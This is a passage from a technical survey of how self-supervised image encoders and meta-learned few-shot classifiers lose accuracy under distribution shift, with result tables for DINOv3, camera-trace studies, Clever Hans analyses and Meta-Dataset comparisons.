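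The temperature experiments count against connectivity as a complete explanation. Connectivity depends only on the images and the augmentations, but when Robinson and colleagues changed only the temperature, a different feature became the easiest to read. So the loss must matter too, although the connectivity proof uses a loss with no temperature.

*Zero-Flow Encoders* (2026) also suggests that the training loss contributes to spurious feature learning. It compares SimCLR with an encoder that has the same architecture and also learns from multiple views, but is trained with a different objective. After the researchers added a watermark to the images, SimCLR's loss quickly stopped improving and its features became much less useful. Both encoders captured the watermark, but the other encoder retained more information about the rest of the image.

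The exact flaw in the loss is less clear. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) attributes suppression to the term that spreads the features out, because the model can satisfy that term with a single evenly distributed feature. But in the experiment described earlier, rewarding spread-out features made a supervised network more robust to corruption. The labels may explain the difference, since the supervised network still had to learn the class.

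Explanations that depend on matching views do not apply directly to masked autoencoders (MAEs), which learn by filling in missing patches, but these models have similar problems. On CelebA, Zhu and colleagues found that MAE also learned the exceptions, blond men, more slowly. *Corner Cases* (2025), which tests ImageNet models on objects of different sizes and positions with misleading backgrounds, reports that a masked autoencoder failed in the same pattern as the other models. It did worse than every other architecture on one of the four groups of images.

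## How do large self-supervised encoders fare under shift?

Most of the encoders described so far learned from ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs or from smaller collections. Meta's DINOv2 learned from 142 million images, and its successor, DINOv3, from about 1.7 billion. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) tested both encoders on ImageNet and several shifted versions. They froze each encoder, fitted a linear head on ordinary ImageNet photographs and used that head on every test set, so the figures for shifted images correspond to *S*.

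ImageNet-R contains renditions such as paintings and toys, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ObjectNet shows household objects at odd angles and in unusual places. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the drop from ImageNet in brackets.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Renditions | Sketches | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
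| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 (7.8) | 81.1 (6.2) | 65.4 (21.9) | 81.7 (5.6) | 66.4 (20.9) |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 (7.0) | 91.1 (−2.7) | 71.3 (17.1) | 86.9 (1.5) | 79.0 (9.4) |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 77.1 (8.8) | 75.6 (10.3) | 64.0 (21.9) | 71.6 (14.3) | 69.7 (16.2) |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 (7.5) | 92.2 (−3.1) | 71.8 (17.3) | 84.6 (4.5) | 78.6 (10.5) |
| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 81.6 (7.7) | 92.2 (−2.9) | 71.9 (17.4) | 89.0 (0.3) | 80.2 (9.1) |

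Web-DINO is a self-supervised encoder trained on uncurated web images. SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder learned by matching images to captions, as CLIP did. Captions are a form of supervision, so these two are included only for comparison.

DINOv3 lost less accuracy than DINOv2 on every shifted set. It lost less than half as much on ObjectNet, although its ImageNet accuracy was only 1.1 points higher. It came within about two points of the better caption-trained encoder on every set. Every encoder in the table still lost at least 17 points on sketches.

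The drops also depend on which classes each set contains. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each cover only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and ObjectNet shares only 113 with it. This difference in classes may be why accuracy appears to rise on ImageNet-R. Comparing encoders on the same set is therefore safer than comparing one encoder's accuracy across sets.

Siméoni and colleagues report error on corrupted images relative to AlexNet's, so subtracting it from ImageNet accuracy doesn't give the drop in accuracy. DINOv3 had the lowest score, 19.6, followed by the Perception Encoder (22.7), DINOv2 (24.1), SigLIP 2 (30.0) and Web-DINO (31.2). On the same scale, the supervised ResNet-50 in the original ImageNet-C paper scored 76.7.

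### Data, size or training objective?

DINOv3 has 6.7 billion parameters and DINOv2 has 1.1 billion, and the two also differ in training data, training length and loss. Most of DINOv3's images came from a pool of 17 billion public Instagram pictures, and one training batch in ten contained only ImageNet photographs, without their labels. A pool that large very likely includes many paintings, toys and drawings, so renditions and sketches were probably not new to the encoder, although they were new to the linear head, which learned from photographs.

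Larger encoders don't always lose less accuracy under shift. Web-DINO has about as many parameters as DINOv3 but lost 14.3 points on ImageNet-A, where the much smaller DINOv2 lost 5.6. EVA-CLIP, a caption-trained encoder with 18 billion parameters, scored 71.9% on ObjectNet, about seven points below DINOv3.

Comparing the smaller DINOv3 encoders with one another is a better test of the effect of size, because Siméoni and colleagues trained them all to reproduce the outputs of the largest model. The ImageNet figures in this table use a corrected set of labels.

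| Parameters | ImageNet | Renditions | ObjectNet | Drop to ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 million | 87.0 | 60.4 | 50.9 | 36.1 |
| 86 million | 89.3 | 76.7 | 64.1 | 25.2 |
| 300 million | 90.2 | 88.1 | 74.8 | 15.4 |
| 840 million | 90.3 | 90.0 | 78.6 | 11.7 |
| 6.7 billion | 90.4 | 91.1 | 79.0 | 11.4 |

The encoder with 840 million parameters was 3.3 points more accurate than the smallest one on ImageNet and 27.7 points more accurate on ObjectNet. A developer who tested only on ImageNet would have seen little reason to choose the larger encoder. Most of the gain was already present at 300 million parameters. The smaller encoders were trained to copy a much larger one, so their accuracy reflects the capacity of a small encoder and may be higher than it would reach by learning from the images alone.

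Encoders of equal size also differ in accuracy under shift. At 300 million parameters, DINOv2 scored 64.7% on ObjectNet and DINOv3 scored 74.8%. Two caption-trained encoders of that size, SigLIP 2 and the Perception Encoder, scored 75.0% and 74.9%, almost no better than DINOv3. At 86 million parameters, SigLIP 2 led DINOv3 by 2.8 points on ObjectNet and 3.9 on renditions.

A shorter experiment varied only the training images. With raw web images, the encoder scored 84.8% on ImageNet and 70.3% on ObjectNet, a drop of 14.5 points. The final curated mixture raised both scores by about the same amount, to 87.2% and 72.8%, so the drop was almost unchanged at 14.4 points. When Siméoni and colleagues used only images similar to those in standard datasets, ImageNet accuracy was 1.9 points higher than with raw images but ObjectNet accuracy only 0.4 points higher, so the drop grew to 16.0. Choosing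 training images that resemble a benchmark can therefore improve the original score without improving accuracy on shifted images much. The finished DINOv3, trained for at least five times as long and then refined at higher resolution, had a drop of only 9.4 points, though it may have been tested on larger images than the encoders in the short experiment.

The closest comparison with label supervision uses ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. One version was trained with DINOv3, learning from the 6.7-billion-parameter teacher, and the other was trained on the labels of ImageNet-22k, a larger relative of ImageNet. With images 256 pixels wide, the large supervised network scored 89.6% on ImageNet and its DINOv3 counterpart scored 88.9%. The DINOv3 network led by 22.9 points on renditions (81.3% to 58.4%) but by only 4.3 on ObjectNet (59.3% to 55.0%). At 512 pixels its ObjectNet lead was about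 four times as large, at 17.5 points, partly because the supervised network became less accurate on the larger images.

### Images that the web rarely supplies

Large web image collections contain far fewer camera-trap pictures or microscope slides than paintings. In November 2026, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues compared four encoders of about 307 million parameters on 18 datasets in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They fitted a new head on each dataset, so the results resemble *R* and include no loss from reusing an old head.

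On a set of sketches, DINOv3 scored 77.4%, DINOv2 73.9% and a supervised Vision Transformer 45.1%. On iWildCam, a set of wildlife photos from automatic cameras, DINOv3 scored 67.1%, below DINOv2's 70.1% and only 4.3 points above the supervised network. On RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells, DINOv3 scored 5.1%, DINOv2 4.8% and the supervised network 2.1%. Despite DINOv3's scale, a linear head could classify few of the cells correctly from its features.

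Some of the information missing from the last layer's output was available elsewhere in the network. Researchers usually fit the head on that output, but Odonnat and colleagues also tried other layers and the intermediate steps inside each layer. For DINOv3, the best choice raised accuracy by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, 5.8 on iWildCam and 4.9 on RxRx1, where accuracy nearly doubled. In a separate test, they fitted heads on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on corrupted ones. As the corruption became more severe, the benefit of choosing the best layer grew, and that layer was earlier in the network. These gains are upper limits because the team used test accuracy to pick the location.

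DINOv3's accuracy on everyday photographs varies with household income almost as much as DINOv2's, although it has six times as many parameters and was trained on twelve times as many images, among other changes. Siméoni and colleagues found that DINOv3 scored 69.6% on photographs from low-income households and 90.9% on those from high-income households, a gap of 21.3 points, compared with 23.1 for DINOv2. The gap between Africa and Europe fell from 15.7 points to 14.0.

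### Traces of the camera

Accuracy on shifted images doesn't show what a classifier relies on, so researchers have also studied particular nuisance factors, such as the camera that took a picture. If a linear classifier can predict the camera from an encoder's features, the features contain information about the camera. A head trained on those features to recognise dogs may still ignore that information, and a head that uses it will lose accuracy only when the relation between cameras and classes changes. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether the features encode the camera, whether the head uses that information, and whether using it lowers accuracy under shift.

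Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, examined 47 published encoders, of which 12 were self-supervised, 11 were trained on labels and 24 were trained on captions. They first tested whether an encoder's features reveal how an image was processed. They processed ImageNet pictures in slightly different ways, for example with six settings of JPEG compression, and fitted a linear classifier to predict the setting from the features. With caption-trained encoders, the classifier's accuracy could exceed 80% for compression, sharpening and resizing. Accuracy was generally lowest with self-supervised encoders.

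To test whether the encoders retain traces of the camera, the researchers covered 95% of each picture, so that the subject gave little help, and tried to predict the camera's manufacturer from each encoder's output. Random guessing among the nine manufacturers would be right 11% of the time. Accuracy was above 20% with every caption-trained encoder and above 30% with some. It was also well above chance with the self-supervised encoders, though never above 30%.

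A second test measured whether compression affected the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier. In one arrangement, only training images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image. In the other, only training images of the wrong classes did. The difference in accuracy between the two was largest for caption-trained encoders and smallest for self-supervised ones. When all the training images had one compression setting and the test image had another, accuracy was usually only slightly below normal. A standard corruption test, which changes every test image in the same way, would have missed most of this effect.

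The type of camera also affected how well encoders found a matching picture. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one picture of each pair to search for the other. Every encoder did worse when the wrong pictures came from the same type of camera as the query. One encoder found the right picture almost every time when the wrong pictures came from the other type of camera, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type. Encoders trained on captions were again affected most.

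### Why do encoders record the camera?

In August 2026, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, proposed that encoders learn these traces because they help to predict the labels or captions. Photographers tend to shoot football with long lenses, for instance, so traces of a long lens make football more likely. To measure how far compression interferes with classification, they used the difference between the two arrangements described above:

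$$\Delta = \left| A_{\text{correct class shares setting}} - A_{\text{wrong classes share setting}} \right|$$

For a supervised ResNet-50 with a normal accuracy of 78.2%, Δ was 2.7 points for compression and 4.2 points for resizing. Both arrangements are extreme, so a realistic change in compression would probably reduce accuracy by less.

In their main experiment, they varied the correlation between compression and class by recompressing ImageNet's training pictures with 22 JPEG settings and assigning one setting to each class. A chosen share of pictures received their class's setting and the rest a random one. As this share rose, the networks' features contained more information about compression, and Δ grew as well. With a strong correlation, accuracy fell on the ordinary test pictures but rose on test pictures compressed by the same rule, so these supervised networks were using compression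 to classify pictures. Resizing, camera make and aperture also became easier to predict from the features, although the researchers had not tied them to the classes.

Training with captions gave a similar but less complete result. Stojnić and colleagues took about 40 million captioned web images with recorded camera settings and built three training sets of 6.4 million images each, with a strong, natural or weak association between camera settings and caption topics. Encoders trained on the strong association did worse at finding the same scene photographed with another camera, but the camera settings did not become consistently easier to predict from their features.

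None of these controlled experiments trained a self-supervised encoder. DINO and DINOv2 were tested only as already trained models, and they were among the less sensitive. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that self-supervised encoders benefit from having no labels to predict but still learn some traces, because two views of one photograph come from the same camera. This explanation is still a hypothesis, though it fits the earlier account of shortcuts in view matching.

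Augmentation probably helps too. DINOv2 is trained on views with altered colours, some of which are also randomly blurred or converted to grey. When Stojnić and colleagues added these three alterations to the training of the supervised ResNet-50, Δ fell from 2.7 to 1.4 points for compression and from 4.2 to 1.8 for resizing, while normal accuracy fell by 0.9. Ramos and colleagues had also found that such alterations reduced the influence of compression in a caption-trained encoder. But SigLIP doesn't use heavy augmentation and still carries fewer traces of compression than some other caption-trained encoders, so augmentation can't be the only cause.

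The alterations also raised the ResNet-50's accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on renditions and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. Weaker camera traces may not explain all of this gain, since training on grey pictures could help with sketches directly. Stojnić and colleagues also tried adding one linear layer to already trained encoders to suppress information about compression. This helped many of the more sensitive encoders on shifted images but sometimes made DINOv2 less accurate.

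### People beside the fish

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but actually responded to its questioner's movements. Researchers use the name for models that give right answers for the wrong reasons. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for this fault in SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which both match views of an image, and in two caption-trained encoders, CLIP and its medical variant PubMedCLIP. All four were ResNet-50 networks, much smaller than DINOv3, but the study examined which parts of two pictures make their features similar, information that accuracy tables can't provide.

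The method starts from the similarity of two images, *f*(*x*) · *f*(*x*′), which is a sum over the individual features. An established technique called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the value of each feature among the parts of the picture that produced it. Multiplying these shares for the two images and adding over all features *k* gives

$$\mathrm{BiLRP} = \sum_k \mathrm{LRP}(f_k(x)) \otimes \mathrm{LRP}(f_k(x'))$$

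The result is a score for every pair of patches, with one patch from each picture. A high score for two patches of human skin means the people in the pictures contributed to the similarity. The method needs no class labels, so researchers can use it to examine the encoder before fitting a classification head.

Kauffmann and colleagues found that in pictures of fish, every encoder responded to the people and hardly to the fish. In pictures of garbage trucks, CLIP relied on a printed logo, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on the truck. They then fitted heads to tell apart eight kinds of truck and 16 kinds of fish. To test the heads on images where these cues no longer helped, they added the logo to every truck picture, kept only the fish pictures with people, and rebalanced the fish classes.

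| Encoder | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo on all | Fish, original | Fish, people in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 |
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 |
| Supervised | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 |

On the fish, Barlow Twins lost 7.5 points, SimCLR lost 3.6, and the supervised network lost 2.0. The supervised network's loss may partly reflect harder pictures, since a fish in someone's hands can be small or half hidden. Barlow Twins lost clearly more than the supervised network, and SimCLR lost slightly more. On the trucks, neither Barlow Twins nor SimCLR lost more than the supervised network, while CLIP lost 4.5 points.

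There is also evidence that the text caused CLIP's loss of accuracy. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, accuracy on the pictures with logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, and accuracy on the originals stayed at about 85%. They did not try this on the two self-supervised encoders, so the link between people in the pictures and errors on fish is less certain.

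The largest fall in accuracy was in a medical test. A classifier using PubMedCLIP's features distinguished chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients from others with 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes. Nearly two thirds of the negative test images came from a different collection than the positive ones, and the classifier got all of these right. On images from the COVID-19 collection alone, accuracy was 75.2%, and 40% of the patients without COVID-19 received a false positive. Written annotations on the X-rays had led the encoder to represent pairs of COVID-19 images as similar. The 40% figure rests on only 25 images, and the encoder was supervised with captions, so the result is weak evidence about self-supervised encoders.

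Kauffmann and colleagues blame the training method more than the data. They argue that cropping favours people because a person in the centre of a picture often appears in both views. Stojnić and colleagues put more weight on correlations in the training set. The two causes can act together, since cropping can make people prominent in the features, and a correlation between people and certain fish can lead the head to use those features.

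### Stains and scanners in pathology

Pathology encoders such as UNI and Virchow learned by self-supervision from large collections of scanned slides. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* notes that they might be expected to cope with differences in staining and equipment because their training slides came from many laboratories and scanners. It also cites an independent clinical benchmark in which no encoder was consistently best and accuracy still varied appreciably between sites.

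*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on 14 types of soft-tissue tumour, including UNI-v2, Virchow, an ordinary ResNet-50, and CONCH-v1.5, which comes from a family trained on images and text. The specialised pathology models were more accurate than ResNet-50 on slides from the original institution and from others. The accuracy of the best ones still fell by 6–10% on slides stained by several institutions. Differences between scanners were a dominant source of the loss.

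Some models that encode small tiles of a slide still grouped their features partly by scanner, while those that encode whole slides did so less. Tumour type influenced UNI-v2's features more than the stain or scanner did. Accuracy also fell when the slides came from elsewhere. These findings don't establish that the classifiers used the scanner as a clue to the diagnosis, because a different scanner can also blur or recolour details needed for the diagnosis.

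Adding a few externally stained slides to the classifier's training data greatly reduced the accuracy loss. Much of the loss therefore came from the classifier, and the encoders had kept information that a retrained classifier could use. The same was true of the autoencoders on Camelyon17, although they were small and their accuracy had initially dropped much more.

### Has scale moved the problem to subtler cues?

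A head can learn a shortcut even on an encoder as accurate as DINOv3. Bender, Kunz and colleagues fitted a linear head on a 300-million-parameter DINOv3 encoder to tell freight cars from passenger cars in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (October 2026). They used an image generator to change one feature of a picture at a time and checked whether the answer changed. Adding or removing a central view down a receding railway track reversed the head's decision in 40 verified cases, which is direct evidence that the classifier used that view as a cue.

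The loss in accuracy was small. The head was 96.4% accurate on average across the four combinations of car type and track, and retraining it on the altered pictures raised this to 97.2% without changing the encoder. Accuracy may be lower for one of the combinations, but an average error rate of 3.6% allows for a much smaller failure than in the Waterbirds results, where small encoders misclassified about half the images in their worst group.

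There is little evidence that larger encoders depend more on subtle cues. Ramos and colleagues counted how often a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera. The share was 58.3% for MoCo-v3, trained on ImageNet alone, and 54.1% for the larger DINOv2, trained on over a hundred times as many images. For one version of CLIP it was 70.0%. DINOv2 and MoCo-v3 also differ in their losses and augmentations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of scale, but it is some evidence against the idea that scale created the camera problem. Neither camera study ran a direct test, which would train one self-supervised method on collections of increasing size and measure Δ for each.

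## How much do meta-learned classifiers lose in a new domain?

A meta-learned classifier gets a new head in every episode, so any accuracy it loses in a new domain must be due to its features, how it uses the support set, or harder images. Unless stated otherwise, the drops below are measured from accuracy on novel classes in the training domain to accuracy on novel classes in the new domain.

### From everyday objects to birds

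In *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) retrained four meta-learners and two transfer baselines under the same conditions, including a ResNet-18 encoder and images 224 pixels wide. For the cross-domain test, they trained the models on all of *mini*ImageNet and tested them on 5-way 5-shot episodes drawn from 50 species in CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. For the comparison within *mini*ImageNet, they trained the models on only its 64 base classes.

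The meta-learners included MAML, ProtoNet, MatchingNet and RelationNet. MatchingNet compares a query with every support image and averages the similarities for each class, while RelationNet trains a small network to make the comparison. The baseline uses a linear head, and Baseline++ uses a cosine-similarity head, which draws images of the same class closer together during training.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with drops computed before rounding. The last column is for models trained on 100 other bird species instead of *mini*ImageNet.

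| Method | *mini*ImageNet | Birds | Drop | Birds, trained on birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74.3 | 65.6 | 8.7 | 82.9 |
| Baseline++ | 75.7 | 62.0 | 13.6 | 83.6 |
| ProtoNet | 73.7 | 62.0 | 11.7 | 86.6 |
| RelationNet | 69.8 | 57.7 | 12.1 | 84.1 |
| MatchingNet | 68.9 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 84.5 |
| MAML | 65.7 | 51.3 | 14.4 | 83.5 |

MatchingNet lost the most accuracy, followed by MAML. MatchingNet lost 32% of its accuracy above the 20% chance level, MAML lost 31%, and the plain baseline lost 16%.

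These drops are based on comparing accuracy on birds with accuracy on everyday objects, which may differ in difficulty, and the models tested on birds had trained on more classes. The last column gives a cleaner comparison because the test images are always birds and only the training images change. Training on everyday objects instead of birds lowered accuracy most for MAML, by 32.1 points, followed by MatchingNet at 31.4, ProtoNet at 24.6 and the plain baseline at 17.3. ProtoNet led the plain baseline by nearly four points when both had trained on birds, but trailed it by about three and a half when both had trained on everyday objects. Training in episodes therefore helped ProtoNet only when the test images came from the domain it had trained on.

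Chen and colleagues suspected that the meta-learners adapted too little to the support images. MAML's accuracy on birds improved a good deal when they gave it 100 gradient steps at test time instead of a few, the same number the baseline's new head received. MatchingNet's accuracy also improved a good deal when they fitted a new head on its features. Fitting a new head could make ProtoNet less accurate, however, when the domain had hardly changed.

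*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* also found that earlier comparisons had underrated the baseline by training it without data augmentation. With a small four-layer network on *mini*ImageNet, augmentation raised the baseline's accuracy from 54.5% to 62.5%. Switching to ResNet-18 and larger images raised the baseline's accuracy by another 11.7 points and MAML's by only 3.0.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained four-layer networks on Omniglot, a set of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, leaving out the Latin characters. They tested the networks on the handwritten digits and Latin letters of EMNIST. With one labelled image per class, the meta-learners did better than the two baselines, scoring between 70.4% (ProtoNet) and 75.6% (RelationNet) against 63.9% and 64.7%. With five images per class, all six methods were within three points of each other. Chen and colleagues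 had not used data augmentation for characters, and they blame this for the baselines' lower scores, since it may have let the baselines overfit the base classes. The new domain was also fairly close to the old one, since both contain single handwritten characters.

### Wider tests: Meta-Dataset and BSCD-FSL

*Meta-Dataset* (Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) combines ten datasets, because one pair can't show how a method copes with new domains in general. The ten are ImageNet, Omniglot, aircraft, birds, textures, QuickDraw doodles, fungi, flowers, traffic signs and MSCOCO, a set of everyday objects. Traffic signs and MSCOCO contribute no training classes, and the other eight contribute different classes to training and testing. ImageNet's classes are split by meaning, so all the test classes are devices and all the validation classes are carnivores.

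The episodes also vary more than the usual 5-way ones. Each uses classes from a single dataset, typically 5 to 50, with up to 500 support images divided unequally among them. For a method trained only on episodes with five classes and five images per class, these episodes would differ from the training episodes even in the same domain.

Triantafillou and colleagues also introduced a meta-learner called ProtoMAML. In each episode, it starts with the linear head that ProtoNet would compute from the support images, then updates the whole network with gradient steps, as MAML does. On Meta-Dataset, it beat first-order MAML, a version of MAML that needs less compute, by a large margin.

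Researchers later added three datasets to Meta-Dataset. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) describes two ways to use the expanded collection. A model can train on eight datasets, leaving five unseen, or on ImageNet alone, leaving twelve unseen. The second is a much harder test of domain shift, so a Meta-Dataset average is hard to interpret without knowing which datasets the model trained on.

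In 2020, Guo and colleagues introduced BSCD-FSL (Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning), whose test images move further away from photographs of objects. Training always uses *mini*ImageNet. *SVasP* (2024) lists four test sets: CropDiseases (about 87,000 pictures of crops), EuroSAT (satellite images in ten classes), ISIC (skin lesions) and ChestX (108,948 X-rays from 32,717 patients).

*Interpretable Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Rectified Target-Domain Local Alignment* (2026) compares some of these datasets with *mini*ImageNet. The crop pictures are natural photographs of a specialised subject. Satellite images have the colours of natural scenes but no perspective. Chest X-rays, the least similar of the four, have no perspective or colour and don't show a natural scene.

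*Self-training for Few-shot Transfer Across Extreme Task Differences* (2020) reports that Guo and colleagues found that the leading few-shot methods failed on this benchmark. The plain transfer baseline also did best here among the existing methods, beating others that included one designed for cross-domain tasks. But every method had learned from *mini*ImageNet alone, so the result doesn't show how either approach would do with broader training.

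### Meta-learners against large transfer models

In 2021, Dumoulin, Houlsby and colleagues combined Meta-Dataset with VTAB, a transfer-learning benchmark, in *A Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark to Compare Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches*. VTAB has three kinds of task: natural photographs, specialised images such as satellite pictures and tissue scans, and "structured" tasks such as counting objects or judging their distance. Each task supplies 1,000 labelled images, far more than an ordinary few-shot episode. After removing overlaps, they had 8 Meta-Dataset sources and 18 VTAB tasks for testing.

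The transfer methods were MD-Transfer, a baseline from Meta-Dataset, and Big Transfer (BiT), a supervised network with a simple fine-tuning recipe. The meta-learners included ProtoNet, ProtoMAML and CrossTransformers, which compares images region by region. The table shows accuracies for models trained only on ImageNet. These figures come from an earlier version of the study, *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* (2021).

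| Method | Encoder | Image width | Meta-Dataset | VTAB, natural | VTAB, specialised | VTAB, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | ResNet-18 | 126 | 53.8 | 46.9 | 59.5 | 29.6 |
| ProtoMAML | ResNet-18 | 126 | 57.1 | 50.4 | 72.8 | 30.1 |
| MD-Transfer | ResNet-18 | 126 | 63.2 | 52.8 | 73.5 | 49.9 |
| BiT | ResNet-18 | 126 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 77.8 | 53.1 |
| CrossTransformers | ResNet-34 | 224 | 71.6 | 61.1 | 67.3 | 34.1 |
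| BiT | ResNet-101x3 | 224 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 82.0 | 57.9 |

The first four rows are the fairest comparison because their models use the same encoder size and image size. ProtoNet had the lowest accuracy of the four in every column. It trailed the small BiT model by 14 points on Meta-Dataset and by more on each part of VTAB, up to 23.5 points on structured tasks. The largest gap on a single Meta-Dataset source was on traffic signs, where ProtoNet scored 50.3% and MD-Transfer scored 85.3%.

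On Meta-Dataset, a benchmark built for meta-learning, the meta-learner CrossTransformers scored 71.6%. This was about the same as the 71.5% scored by a BiT ResNet-18, a transfer model tested on images of the same size, though CrossTransformers had the larger encoder. On VTAB as a whole, CrossTransformers scored 50.5%, well below the BiT model's 64.3%.

Some of BiT's lead on VTAB may come from how the researchers tuned it. They chose its settings using validation images from the VTAB tasks and trained it for 2,500 or 10,000 steps on each task. They chose the settings of ProtoNet and ProtoMAML on Meta-Dataset episodes, and ProtoMAML took only ten steps. MD-Transfer's settings also came from Meta-Dataset episodes, but it still scored 56.1% on VTAB with 100 steps, ahead of CrossTransformers and almost ten points above ProtoMAML. When the researchers gave ProtoMAML settings closer to MD-Transfer's,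 including 100 steps, it improved on both benchmarks, so part of its loss came from stopping too early.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks and between transfer models. On specialised images, ProtoMAML averaged 72.8% and MD-Transfer 73.5%, but ProtoMAML was four to eight points worse on three of the four tasks and 15 points better on the fourth, which grades eye disease from retinal photographs. ProtoMAML also scored higher on MSCOCO, 43.3% to 39.7%. The two ResNet-18 transfer models differed from each other as much as they differed from the meta-learners. On birds, BiT scored 81.7% and MD-Transfer 61.2%, while on traffic signs MD-Transfer led by 16 points. Whether a meta-learner looks robust or fragile can therefore depend on which transfer model it is compared with.

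Training on more domains helped the meta-learners mostly in those domains. When the researchers added base classes from six more Meta-Dataset sources, ProtoMAML's accuracy rose from 68.4% to 90.2% on Omniglot and from 58.2% to 82.1% on aircraft. Its accuracy fell by about four points on both traffic signs and MSCOCO, which supplied no training classes, and its VTAB average fell slightly, from 46.3% to 45.0%. MD-Transfer's accuracy changed by less than two points on each of the eight sources, but its extra training used a very small step size and may hardly have changed the encoder.

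A meta-learner trained on larger images soon closed part of the gap. Meta-learners had been limited to small images because training in episodes processes a whole support set at once, which takes a lot of memory. *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (2021) presents LITE, a method that eases this limit. With larger images, the meta-learner Simple CNAPs rose from 68.4% to 73.9% on Meta-Dataset, where the BiT ResNet-18 scored 71.5%. On VTAB's natural photographs it rose from 49.5% to 65.2%, within about three points of BiT. On structured tasks it stayed near 31%, while BiT scored 53%. Small images therefore explain much of the deficit on photographs and none of it on structured tasks, although the two models also had different encoders.

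### Where larger models gave no gain

Making transfer models larger didn't help in every new domain, which suggests that size alone doesn't explain why they do well. The next table shows BiT's results as the encoder grows and then as its training data grows from ImageNet to JFT, a collection of 300 million images. It includes CrossTransformers, trained on ImageNet alone, for comparison.

| Test images | BiT ResNet-18, small images | BiT ResNet-50 | BiT ResNet-101x3 | BiT ResNet-101x3, JFT | CrossTransformers |
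|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81.7 | 90.8 | 91.0 | 97.1 | 72.9 |
| MSCOCO | 57.8 | 65.7 | 69.7 | 76.4 | 51.4 |
| Omniglot | 71.9 | 68.0 | 72.4 | 76.5 | 84.6 |
| QuickDraw | 64.8 | 66.6 | 65.1 | 71.3 | 73.3 |
| Traffic signs | 69.5 | 73.5 | 76.2 | 69.1 | 80.1 |

Accuracy rose with both encoder size and data on birds and MSCOCO. A larger encoder brought no clear gain on Omniglot's handwritten characters or QuickDraw's doodles, where even the JFT model did no better than CrossTransformers, which has a far smaller encoder. Dumoulin and colleagues say that larger models did worse on Omniglot, but the evidence for a decline is weak because they tested BiT on only 60 episodes per dataset, and its margins of error on Omniglot are four to five points either way.

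More training data seems to have lowered accuracy on traffic signs. The largest BiT encoder scored 76.2% after training on ImageNet, 72.5% after ImageNet-21k (13 million images) and 69.1% after JFT. The margins of error overlap here as well, but accuracy on photographs of house numbers, one of the VTAB tasks, also fell with each larger dataset, from 79.2% to 69.1% to 66.5%.

Another experiment suggests that data helped on birds partly because it included birds, so they were not a new domain for the model. Dumoulin and colleagues removed every class related to aircraft, birds or fungi from JFT, about 3% of its images, and retrained a BiT ResNet-50. Accuracy fell from 92.5% to 79.2% on birds and from 87.1% to 73.1% on aircraft, but by only about a point on fungi. Removing only the JFT images that also appeared in the test sets made almost no difference. Birds were not entirely new in the 2019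 bird test either, because *mini*ImageNet contains a few species, such as the house finch and the robin.

### Does the standard benchmark already contain a shift?

All these losses are measured from accuracy on novel classes in the training domain, which researchers often treat as the unshifted case. Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) argue in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* that this case is already shifted. A meta-learner learns from tasks, and each task is a combination of classes. Training and test tasks can come from the same distribution only if they draw on the same pool of classes, and *mini*ImageNet uses separate pools for the two.

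Chance can't explain why the training tasks contain none of the test classes. If each task drew five classes at random from all 100 in *mini*ImageNet, a task would avoid the 20 test classes with a probability of about 0.32, and ten tasks in a row would do so about once in 90,000 attempts. Meta-learners train on thousands of tasks. If the pool were instead so large that tasks could easily miss the test classes, thousands of tasks would cover far more than the 64 training classes.

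To find out whether this matters, Setlur and colleagues built tests without the shift. In one, each task was to recognise shoes with a particular pair of attributes, and the training and test pairs came from the same random draw. They compared ProtoNet, first-order MAML and two versions of MetaOptNet, one that fits a ridge regression to the support features in each episode and one that fits a support vector machine (SVM). The figures are accuracies in per cent.

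| Method | Shoes, 1,000 training tasks | Shoes, 50 training tasks | *mini*ImageNet, novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoNet | 86.6 | 77.7 | 76.2 |
| MetaOptNet, ridge | 85.6 | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| MetaOptNet, SVM | 85.1 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| First-order MAML | 80.1 | 69.9 | 76.0 |

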